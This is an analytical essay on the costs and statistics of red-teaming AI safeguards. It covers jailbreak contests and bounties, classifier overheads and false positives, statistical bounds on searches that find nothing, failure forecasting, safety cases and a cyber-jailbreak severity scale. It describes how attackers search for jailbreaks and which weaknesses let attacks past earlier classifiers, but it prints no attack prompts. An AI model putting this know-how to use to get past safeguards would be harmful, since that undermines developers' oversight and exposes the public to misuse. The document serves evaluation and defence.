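A success in this contest was much smaller than a universal jailbreak. It meant that one model did one forbidden thing once, such as revealing a secret or misusing a tool. With 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviours, there were only $22 \times 44 = 968$ combinations to break, and each of the top five contestants broke 924 of them. Most of the 62,000 successes must therefore have repeated somebody else's result. Participants together broke all 968, so the prize money came to about $177 per combination.

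The price of a successful attack also varied by model. Attacks succeeded in 1.47% of conversations with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant model, and in 6.49% with Llama 3.3, the least resistant. With the same prize money per attempt, a success cost about $6.50 against the Claude model and $1.50 against Llama.

Much of the contest's cost came on top of the prize money. Somebody had to build the simulated tools, run the models and judge the results, and UK AISI's staff reviewed every appeal by hand. The sponsoring developers, who included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each paid only a fraction of the total cost but received the full set of attacks to use in testing later models.

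Gray Swan opened a larger contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It concerns hidden instructions that hijack an agent as it reads a web page or forum post. This is a different problem from a user who wants harmful help, but the same people often work on both. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that according to the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, fewer people are able and willing to do this work because setting up an attack now takes more technical skill. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, so part of a contest's cost is training future contestants. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks that even an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent without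 years of experience, so the shortage may not last.

### Hired testers and machine time

Before Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic's teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attacked its safeguards. Anthropic puts the effort at "thousands of hours in total", and its *System Card* (2026) concludes from this testing that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

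Even 2,000 hours at $200 an hour would come to $400,000, more than any of the prize pools above. Anthropic may not have paid for all of it, since governments employ some of the testers. It is also unclear how the hours were split between experts and others, or between cyber and biology, so the total is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone searched any one safeguard.

Automated searches add computing costs. The 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI used to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per hour. A company that owns its processors pays less than the rental price, but it can't use them for other work during the search.

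Running a test also takes staff time. For the 2025 bounty, Anthropic's staff selected participants, graded 113 reports, told people which of their answers had passed, and reviewed second attempts. Cunningham and colleagues later gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, partly because better submissions take less time to assess. Their paper lists 29 authors, all at Anthropic, who worked on classifiers, infrastructure, monitoring and the red-teaming programme. Anthropic hasn't published how many hours any of this took.

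### Why hours per finding mislead

Ranking safeguards by how long people had to search can mislead. The 2025 prototype went 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, the public demonstration was broken once in 3,700 hours, and the 2026 production version had one high-risk finding in 1,736 hours. By these figures, the oldest system looks best.

The ranking changes with the definition of success. Nine reports in the first exercise answered at least seven of the ten questions, which is close to the 2026 standard of six out of eight. If those nine count as findings, the prototype had one for every 524 hours and the production version held out more than three times as long. (Some of the nine may have been variations on the same idea, which would narrow the gap.)

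The searchers and the information they had also differed. Anthropic chose the first group partly for experience, whereas anyone could join the public demonstration. The demonstration had an automated grader that told people at once whether an answer was good enough, which made an hour of searching more productive than an hour of guessing. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants had a fixed target. UK AISI's experts sometimes had inside information about the safeguards.

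How red-teamers are paid affects when they stop looking for stronger attacks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants earned the reward for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the rewards between campaigns. They paid more for jailbreaks that answered every question than for narrower ones, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. They also replaced four of the eight questions, so even the rows of their own table can't be compared cleanly.

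"Hours" can also be counted in two ways. The person who made the one high-risk finding against the production version reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the participants together spent 1,736. The total includes everyone who failed, so it's the better guide to how long an average search takes. A developer can fairly quote it, but the successful attacker reported spending far less time.

### What it costs to run the safeguard

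A developer pays for testing only occasionally, but pays for a classifier's computation on every request. After their bounty, Sharma and colleagues built improved classifiers that added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. At that rate, the classifiers' overhead exceeds the bounty's entire $95,000 once a company has spent about $401,000 on running the model itself. A popular service would reach that amount quickly.

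That money buys the company considerable protection. In Anthropic's automated tests, which included the most effective known jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Most of the later savings came from checking in two steps, as OpenAI also does, so that the expensive classifier sees only what a cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one $c_2$, and a share $f$ of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

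$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

In the two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times that of the second classifier. In the production version, the first classifier reads internal activity that the model produces anyway, so $c_1$ is close to zero, and it passes on only 5.5% of traffic. The average falls to 0.055, about an eighth as much, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

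The production version's running cost is reported only relative to the previous generation's. If the previous generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the production version adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two systems guard different models, but the computing cost now seems small.

### What false positives cost

The cost of blocked requests is harder to estimate. The prototype that withstood 4,720 hours of attack in the 2025 bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could never have sold it. The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 production version refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic.

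The last step is smaller than it looks. The 0.38% is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous-generation system, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so a fairer estimate of the reduction is about a third. These rates also include requests that the classifier was right to block, so the share of traffic blocked by mistake must be lower still.

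However, an average over all traffic doesn't show who is affected. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the classifier may affect a chemist every day but never affect someone who asks for recipes.

In an extreme case, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. The company expected many false positives and accepted them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

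Suppose biology makes up 5% of what people want from the model, and refining the classifier takes two months whether or not the model is on sale. Users would lose 5% of two months' use if the developer released the model with a broad block on biology, and all of it if the developer waited for the refined classifier. This calculation treats every request as equally valuable, which a researcher working on a treatment might reasonably dispute.

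The refinement took Anthropic several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Anthropic released the new version in August 2026, and in its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could then ask the full model about their lab results or symptoms, students could use it to learn biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

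If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85% of the requests the old one diverted were ones that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. The effect on users is unclear because Anthropic hasn't said how many biology requests it diverted or how much worse the substitute answers were. The word "generally" leaves open whether the narrower classifier misses some harmful requests that the broad one caught.

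Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company plans to serve these customers through trusted access, which would reduce false positives but add the expense of verifying users' identities.

The safety margin on cyber requests has a similar cost. Anthropic still blocks "a large fraction" of the low-risk dual-use ones, but it does not publish the share, or how many customers it lost over the margin or its 30-day data retention. Developers also generally do not publish their red-teamers' wages, their contractors' fees or the revenue they lose when a launch is delayed. These may well be the largest costs, and without the figures nobody outside a company can say what its safeguards cost.

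### The two bills, stage by stage

Counting only fees, a developer and a criminal would pay roughly the same to find and confirm a first jailbreak, because they can use the same tools. FAR.AI estimated that a first universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost a few hundred dollars, and anyone with the same toolkit could run the same search for that amount.

Fees are only part of the cost of finding a jailbreak. A developer's testers have better access and don't risk being banned, so they should need fewer attempts than an equally skilled criminal. But the criminal can save money by using a method somebody else has already published, if one exists, or by giving up when the search gets expensive. A developer that wants to know how strong its safeguards are has to pay for the failed searches too.

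How hard it is to confirm that a jailbreak works depends on the subject. A criminal who gets a piece of attack code can run it and see whether it works. For a chemical or biological weapon, the only way to check an answer may be to follow the instructions, which Anthropic says is far harder and slower than using a grader. Attackers have reason to worry about accuracy, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

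A developer can compare a suspicious answer with the same model's answer without safeguards. This is cheaper than laboratory testing, but it isn't free or reliable. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports in their bounty had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, for example with long answers that scored points without being very useful. The assumption that both sides pay about the same for the first two stages is therefore fairly accurate for cyberattacks but poor for biology and chemistry, where confirming a jailbreak costs the attacker much more.

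After that the developer's bill grows faster, because the criminal can stop at one good jailbreak. Suppose a safeguard has $N$ flaws, each equally hard to find, and a search takes $m$ hours on average to come across any particular one. The expected time to the first is $m/N$, and the expected time to find them all is

$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With ten flaws and $m = 1{,}000$ hours, finding the first takes 100 hours and finding all ten takes about 2,930, or 29 times as long. Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, and the obscure ones would widen the gap. The developer also doesn't know the number of flaws, $N$, so it can't tell when it has found them all.

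A good repair can close many flaws at once. Cunningham and colleagues found two families of attack that got past the 2025 design, which judged questions and answers separately. They built a classifier that reads each question and its answer together, instead of blocking each attack individually. The number of attempts per high-risk finding rose from about 53,000 to 113,000. At an assumed two cents per attempt, an attacker's expected fees would rise from about $1,070 to $2,260, and the labour of devising the attempts would presumably rise by a similar proportion.

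This repair required an engineering project at Anthropic and, at first, 50% more computation for the classifiers. The attacker has to pay for a new search, give up, or move to another company's model. The repair makes more sense when it raises the price for everyone who attacks the model, and when the harm from one success could be very large. It would be absurd to spend so much if only one criminal were looking and the repair added $1,200 to the fees.

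Once the repair is in place, it no longer affects attackers who have gone elsewhere. The developer and its customers still bear the added computation and the risk of false positives on every request for as long as the safeguard runs. Anthropic's later versions cut the computation to a small fraction of what it had been, so engineering can reduce that burden after a safeguard is deployed. The biologists who still can't use Fable 5 for their work are waiting for a similar reduction in false positives.

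## What a search that finds nothing shows

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 candidates, and 183 people also found none in an estimated 4,720 hours of attacking Anthropic's 2025 prototype. From null results like these, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on how common jailbreaks are among the kinds of attack the testers tried, but we can't prove that no jailbreak exists.

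### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is then $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a run of failures that long would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

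This is the rule of three that FAR.AI used for its lower bound on price. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 90% it becomes 2.3. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such searches would find nothing. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before the search.

Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of their candidates at random, so the upper bound on the share that are universal jailbreaks is 0.3%. Their building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The search therefore doesn't rule out hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks for Fable 5, all made from known parts.

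The same bound still separates the strong models from the weak ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random candidates were universal, which is six times the upper bound that the null result gives for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other 500 candidates can't be pooled with the 1,000 random ones because an expert chose them, but they may be the better evidence. On Gemini, the expert's candidates succeeded about 26 times as often as the random ones. Against Fable 5, all 500 failed, which caps the expert's success rate at 0.6%. If expertise helped as much there as on Gemini, the share of random candidates that succeed would be below about 0.02%. That is a large assumption, because the expert presumably learned what works from models on which some attacks succeed.

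### Random draws and determined attackers

The calculation assumes that the testers sampled at random from the same attacks a real attacker would use, and that they recognised every successful attack.

The sampling was close to random but not uniform. Timm and colleagues spread the pool evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 random candidates each. For a single strategy, the rule of three can only bound the share of working variants at 7%. If one in fifteen variants of some strategy worked, the search would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. The strategies probably also differ in how many combinations they allow, so the figure of 300,000 is only a rough guide.

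The researchers ran the first stage on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. Models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less, so this choice makes the null result slightly stronger.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumptions more seriously. The rule of three bounds the chance that the next randomly drawn attack succeeds, but an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose what to try next. The attempts therefore aren't independent, and the chance of success can rise as the search goes on. The attacker may also end up with an attack that the original building blocks could never have produced. So a bound on static attacks doesn't conflict with UK AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6.

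### When the judge misses a success

A search can also find nothing because the judge failed to recognise a success. FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of successes overall and 33.3% in biology. The obvious correction is to divide the bound by the share of successes they catch, which would raise it from 0.3% to 0.39% overall and 0.45% in biology.

But these rates are for individual answers, and a candidate needed 54 successes out of 72, so small errors on answers can become large errors on candidates. Consider a perfect jailbreak, one that works on every request, and suppose that the graders' misses are independent of one another:

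| Requests | True successes missed | Chance that a perfect jailbreak passes all three stages | Corrected upper bound on the share of such jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | over 99% | 0.3% |
| All domains | 23.6% | about 65% | about 0.5% |
| Biology | 33.3% | about 7% | about 4% |

The errors hardly matter in cyber, but in biology they make the bound about thirteen times as loose, and a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would almost never qualify. The errors probably matter less in biology than the table suggests, because the candidates that passed on Grok 4.3 show that the misses weren't independent.

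The miss rates are uncertain. The biology figure comes from 60 true jailbreaks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 46%. The overall rate was 28.5% until the researchers re-examined the 84 answers on which graders and humans disagreed. They didn't re-examine the answers on which the two agreed, so the review could only lower the measured miss rate. All the true jailbreaks in the sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so nobody knows how often the graders would miss a successful jailbreak of Fable 5.

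The best protection against a faulty grader is for people to read some of the answers. Human labellers read 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and ultimately judged none harmful, so by the rule of three, fewer than 3% of each model's answers were harmful. A universal jailbreak works on at least three-quarters of requests, so fewer than 4% of candidates can have been universal. This bound is looser than 0.3%, but it doesn't depend on the graders. The labellers had at first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks and reversed all five on blind review, so the bound relies on that review.

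### Hours without a find

The rule works for time as well. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

A team that finds nothing in 1,000 hours can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The average time to a first jailbreak could still be as short as 333 hours. For Anthropic's 4,720 hours, the same upper limit is one jailbreak per 1,575 hours, or one per 1,080 if the true number of hours was at the low end of the company's estimate.

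These bounds weight every participant's hours equally. Suppose that only five of the 183 participants had the skill to find a universal jailbreak. At an average of 26 hours each, they contributed 130 useful hours, and the bound becomes one jailbreak per 43 hours of skilled work. An attacker as good as those five could then succeed within about a week, even though the participants searched for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

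The rate isn't constant either, because people learn. This may be why the successes in Anthropic's public demonstration all came in its last two days. So a hundred people who search for ten hours each may all fail where one person searching for 1,000 hours would succeed.

A developer also has to compare its testers' hours with those of everyone who will attack the model after release. At the upper bound of three per 1,000 hours, attackers would find 30 jailbreaks in 10,000 hours combined. To show with 95% confidence that attackers have less than a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak in $H$ hours, the developer would need to test for about $58H$ hours without finding one. For 1,000 hours of attacks, that is 58,000 hours of testing, roughly twelve times what Anthropic's participants spent in 2025.

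### Does the next flaw cost more than the last?

The rule of three does not account for the results of earlier searches. Developers usually search, repair what they find and search again, so a search that finds nothing comes after several that found flaws. Software testers know this pattern from fuzzing, in which a program feeds random inputs to software until something crashes.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs to estimate how much computing power new discoveries take. They simulated thousands of machines by recording when each discovery happened and dividing the times, assuming that twice as many machines would do the same work in half the time. New discoveries would take more computing power than they estimate if coordinating real machines added any overhead.

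With 512 times as many machines, the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities in a standard set of test programs fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding additional vulnerabilities took many more machines, because each one required a constant multiple of the number needed for the one before.

Their model explains why. If a random input has a chance $p_i$ of revealing flaw $i$, the expected number of distinct flaws found after $n$ inputs is

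$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right].$$

Testers find the flaws with large $p_i$ early, so the ones left over are rare. Suppose one flaw turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 10,000 and the next once in 100,000. Testers then find about one more flaw each time they increase the number of inputs tenfold.

Because of this pattern, a defender who has tested heavily with a tool has little to fear from an attacker with the same tool and a similar budget. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five more. An attacker running the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five.

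But a long stretch without new discoveries doesn't always mean that a search is nearly exhausted. When Böhme and Falk spent three months running a fuzzer on libxml2, a widely used program, discoveries unexpectedly picked up again. Progress fell into two distinct phases and was faster in the second.

Diminishing returns seem likely for FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks, which closely resembles fuzzing because it draws combinations blindly and doesn't learn from the results. Skilled people don't search this way. UK AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs, often within hours. If each new jailbreak had taken several times as long to find as the last, the search should soon have become impractical. The published account doesn't give the hours spent on each round, so the time needed may still have been rising.

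There is also a way to estimate what a search has left unseen. I. J. Good developed it from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and statisticians call it Good–Turing estimation. If testers have made $n$ attempts and $f_1$ flaws have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new flaw is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ attempts found a flaw that no other attempt did, so each of those would have found something new even if it had come last. If 100,000 attempts had found 40 flaws, 15 of them only once, the next attempt would have a 0.015% chance of finding a new one. Many duplicate reports in a bug bounty are a good sign by this measure.

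The estimate isn't useful when a search finds nothing, because $f_1$ is then zero and so is the estimated chance of finding anything. The rule of three is better in that case because it gives an upper bound on that chance that is above zero.

It's also hard to decide which jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. A software crash can usually be traced to a particular line of code, but a jailbreak often can't be traced to anything that specific. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. If every combination counts as a separate flaw, each flaw was found once and the estimate is 6.3%, the same as the success rate. If combinations that rely on the same weakness count as one flaw, there may be only a handful of flaws, each found many times, and the estimate drops towards zero.

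### Learning from near misses

All these methods record a failed attempt only as a failure. But a model's answers vary between runs, and a prompt that it refuses today may have a one-in-10,000 chance of working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that don't appear in a small test.

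They measure the elicitation probability of each query in a small test and look at how the highest ones grow with the size of the test. The riskiest of 1,000 queries will usually be more dangerous than the riskiest of 100. For each query, the method converts the elicitation probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that at the top end the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls roughly along a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is then

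$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

and converting it back gives the elicitation probability to expect from the riskiest of $n$ queries.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. A test of 1,000 queries, each run once, would probably have produced no harmful answers.

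To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude trained not to refuse. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the figure rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimating risk is the worse error in a safety forecast, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

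The bad forecasts were very bad, however. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the good 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors may not matter much in absolute terms, but a developer can't know in advance whether its forecast is a good one or a bad one.

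Most of the tests also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were closer there, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

A tester who samples whole answers needs about 300,000 runs, by the rule of three, to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing likely harmful answers more often and then correcting for the imbalance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that recent work with this technique is more efficient than direct sampling. The paper itself proposes using the results of a brief first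 test to choose which apparently safe prompts should get more runs.

Later work has built on the forecasting idea without extending it much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 7,725 queries, using 30% to make the forecast and the other 70% to represent deployment. That is an extrapolation by a factor of 2.3, whereas Jones and colleagues attempted a factor of 100 or more. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps Jones and colleagues' forecasting method fixed and trains AI agents so that their worst cases are easier to predict with it.

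Jones and colleagues never went beyond three orders of magnitude, but they note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, six orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000. They expect the line to continue, but checking this would cost too much. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The method therefore suits a developer worried about millions of ordinary users, or about attackers who repeat known prompts at scale, but it doesn't solve the problem that UK AISI's experts pose.

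### From red-team hours to a safety case

A developer that wants to release a capable model has to turn this kind of evidence into a claim about harm. It can do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the idea to a British defence standard and describes two forms for AI misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do enough damage to matter. Once the model can, the developer needs a control case, an argument that its safeguards will hold against misuse.

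Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer. It concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must first show that helping such people along one known route is the only way its model could raise the risk above a chosen threshold. The argument then runs as follows:

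1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each person has obtained after each hour of work. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add.
3. The developer combines these records into one curve and extends it beyond the hours tested. The curve gives $E(r)$, the time it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests.
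4. An "uplift model" turns the lost time into risk. It counts only the harm that the assistant adds to what novices could do without it.
5. The developer keeps testing after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold.

The fourth step rests on the idea that safeguards work by using up an attacker's patience. The yearly risk is

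$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a success, $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long people persist. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per week, the safeguards delay the progress that would have come at time $r/Q$ until $r/Q + E(r)$.

Suppose a project needs 60 requests. At 10 requests per week, it takes 6 weeks with an unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards adds 20 weeks. Suppose also that novices make 10 attempts per year, that 40% of them would persist for 6 weeks but only 2% for 26 weeks, and that 5% of those who persist succeed. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.01 per year. The developer next subtracts the successes that would have happened without any AI.

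If red-teamers found nothing in 1,000 hours, the curve in this calculation is flat at zero, and the developer has to guess where it would start to rise. By the rule of three, the result supports only the claim that finding a first universal jailbreak takes an average of at least 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. If the average were 333 hours, about a quarter of attackers would find one within 100 hours. Once somebody has a universal jailbreak, each further request takes no extra work, so $E(r)$ stops rising.

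The promise to act within a month addresses some of this uncertainty. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to complete a project. This argument works only for slow harms, and they leave open what to do about threats that somebody could carry out in days, which would include some cyberattacks.

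Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Experts must estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the novices' patience, and red-teaming can't check those estimates. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing cautious values, which at least pushes the errors toward overstating the risk.

The assumption about the red team itself is harder to make cautiously, and it looks like the weakest in the case. The argument requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than individual novices, with at least equal resources and a strong incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them well for results and give them no shares in the company. This may well produce a team more competent than the average novice, but a novice needs no skill if someone more capable has already found a universal jailbreak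 and shared it.

Under one proposal, the red team searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks throughout the deployment, and the developer buys them when the price is low enough. This should catch methods that circulate widely. But the red team wouldn't find a jailbreak that a few people share privately, so it would keep reporting that it had found nothing while the safeguards were already failing. Even without secrecy, a larger group can find jailbreaks that a chosen team misses, as happened when Anthropic opened its 2025 test to the public.

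## How serious a jailbreak is, and the Claude Fable 5 suspension

When a search finds a jailbreak, someone has to judge how serious it is. At least two claims to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 surfaced within days of its launch in June 2026. Anthropic disputed one, made by a hacker. Another, made by researchers at Amazon, led the US government to restrict the model and Anthropic to withdraw it from all customers.

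Counting jailbreaks gives each one equal weight, although the harm they make possible can differ enormously. Suppose jailbreaks fall into levels, each five times as serious as the one below. One jailbreak at level 4 is then as serious as 125 at level 1, so a developer with a hundred reported jailbreaks may be in a better position than a developer with one.

Researchers have had ways to score jailbreaks for some time, but these mostly measure how well an attack works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide of a bounty programme for jailbreaks, uses the formula

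$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD).$$

The terms cover how many vendors and models the attack works on, how flexible it is across subjects, and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that worked on every model and every subject would score 7 out of 10 even if its answers were useless. None of the terms compares the answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere. The Spanish security writer Chema Alonso complains in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026) that many research papers test a jailbreak's impact only against sets of blocked prompts.

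### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published a draft alternative in early July 2026, just after the Fable 5 affair. It had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations a less restricted model for defensive security work. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes:

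| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability only | Many unrelated ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
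| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if its output would help an experienced hacker, and is easy to weaponise if the user needs no experience with AI models. The capability gain is lower if the output is only sometimes right, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the correct answers.

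Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. They may raise the provisional level, for example if the jailbroken model has found a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick repair, but they may not lower it.

Adding scores may seem odd for factors that multiply one another, since a jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets can do roughly ten times the damage. But Anthropic means the levels to be exponential. If each point multiplies the risk by some factor $k$, the total is

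$$R = R_0 \times k^{\,g+b+w+d},$$

where $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ are the four scores, and adding points is the same as multiplying risks. This also explains the exception. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, and no power of $k$ equals zero, so the scale needs a separate rule for that case.

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks questions about whether a school's website runs an outdated version of its blogging software. A student finds a prompt that gets an answer and posts the prompt online. It works on the first try for any website, and anyone can copy it, so it would score highly on breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. But free scanners give the same answer, so the capability gain is zero. The other three scores therefore don't count, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

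At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would be rated CJS-0.

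The rule about zero makes the scale very sensitive to whether reviewers think a jailbreak adds any capability. If they decide that the student's prompt adds none, it gets the lowest level, but if it adds a little, its points for being broad, easy and public all count. Developers and their critics will therefore probably argue mostly about whether a capability gain is zero or small.

The Frontier Model Forum's later draft may reduce this problem. Tom's Hardware reports that it scores four very similar components from zero to three, but treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. This should stop a jailbreak with a small gain from getting a high rating merely because it is widely available. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

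Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security professionals have used since the 2000s to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts how organisations used these ratings to decide what to repair first, although the basic rating doesn't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. US federal policy has since moved away from repair deadlines set by the rating alone. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers what the model is used for. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

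### Three weeks in June

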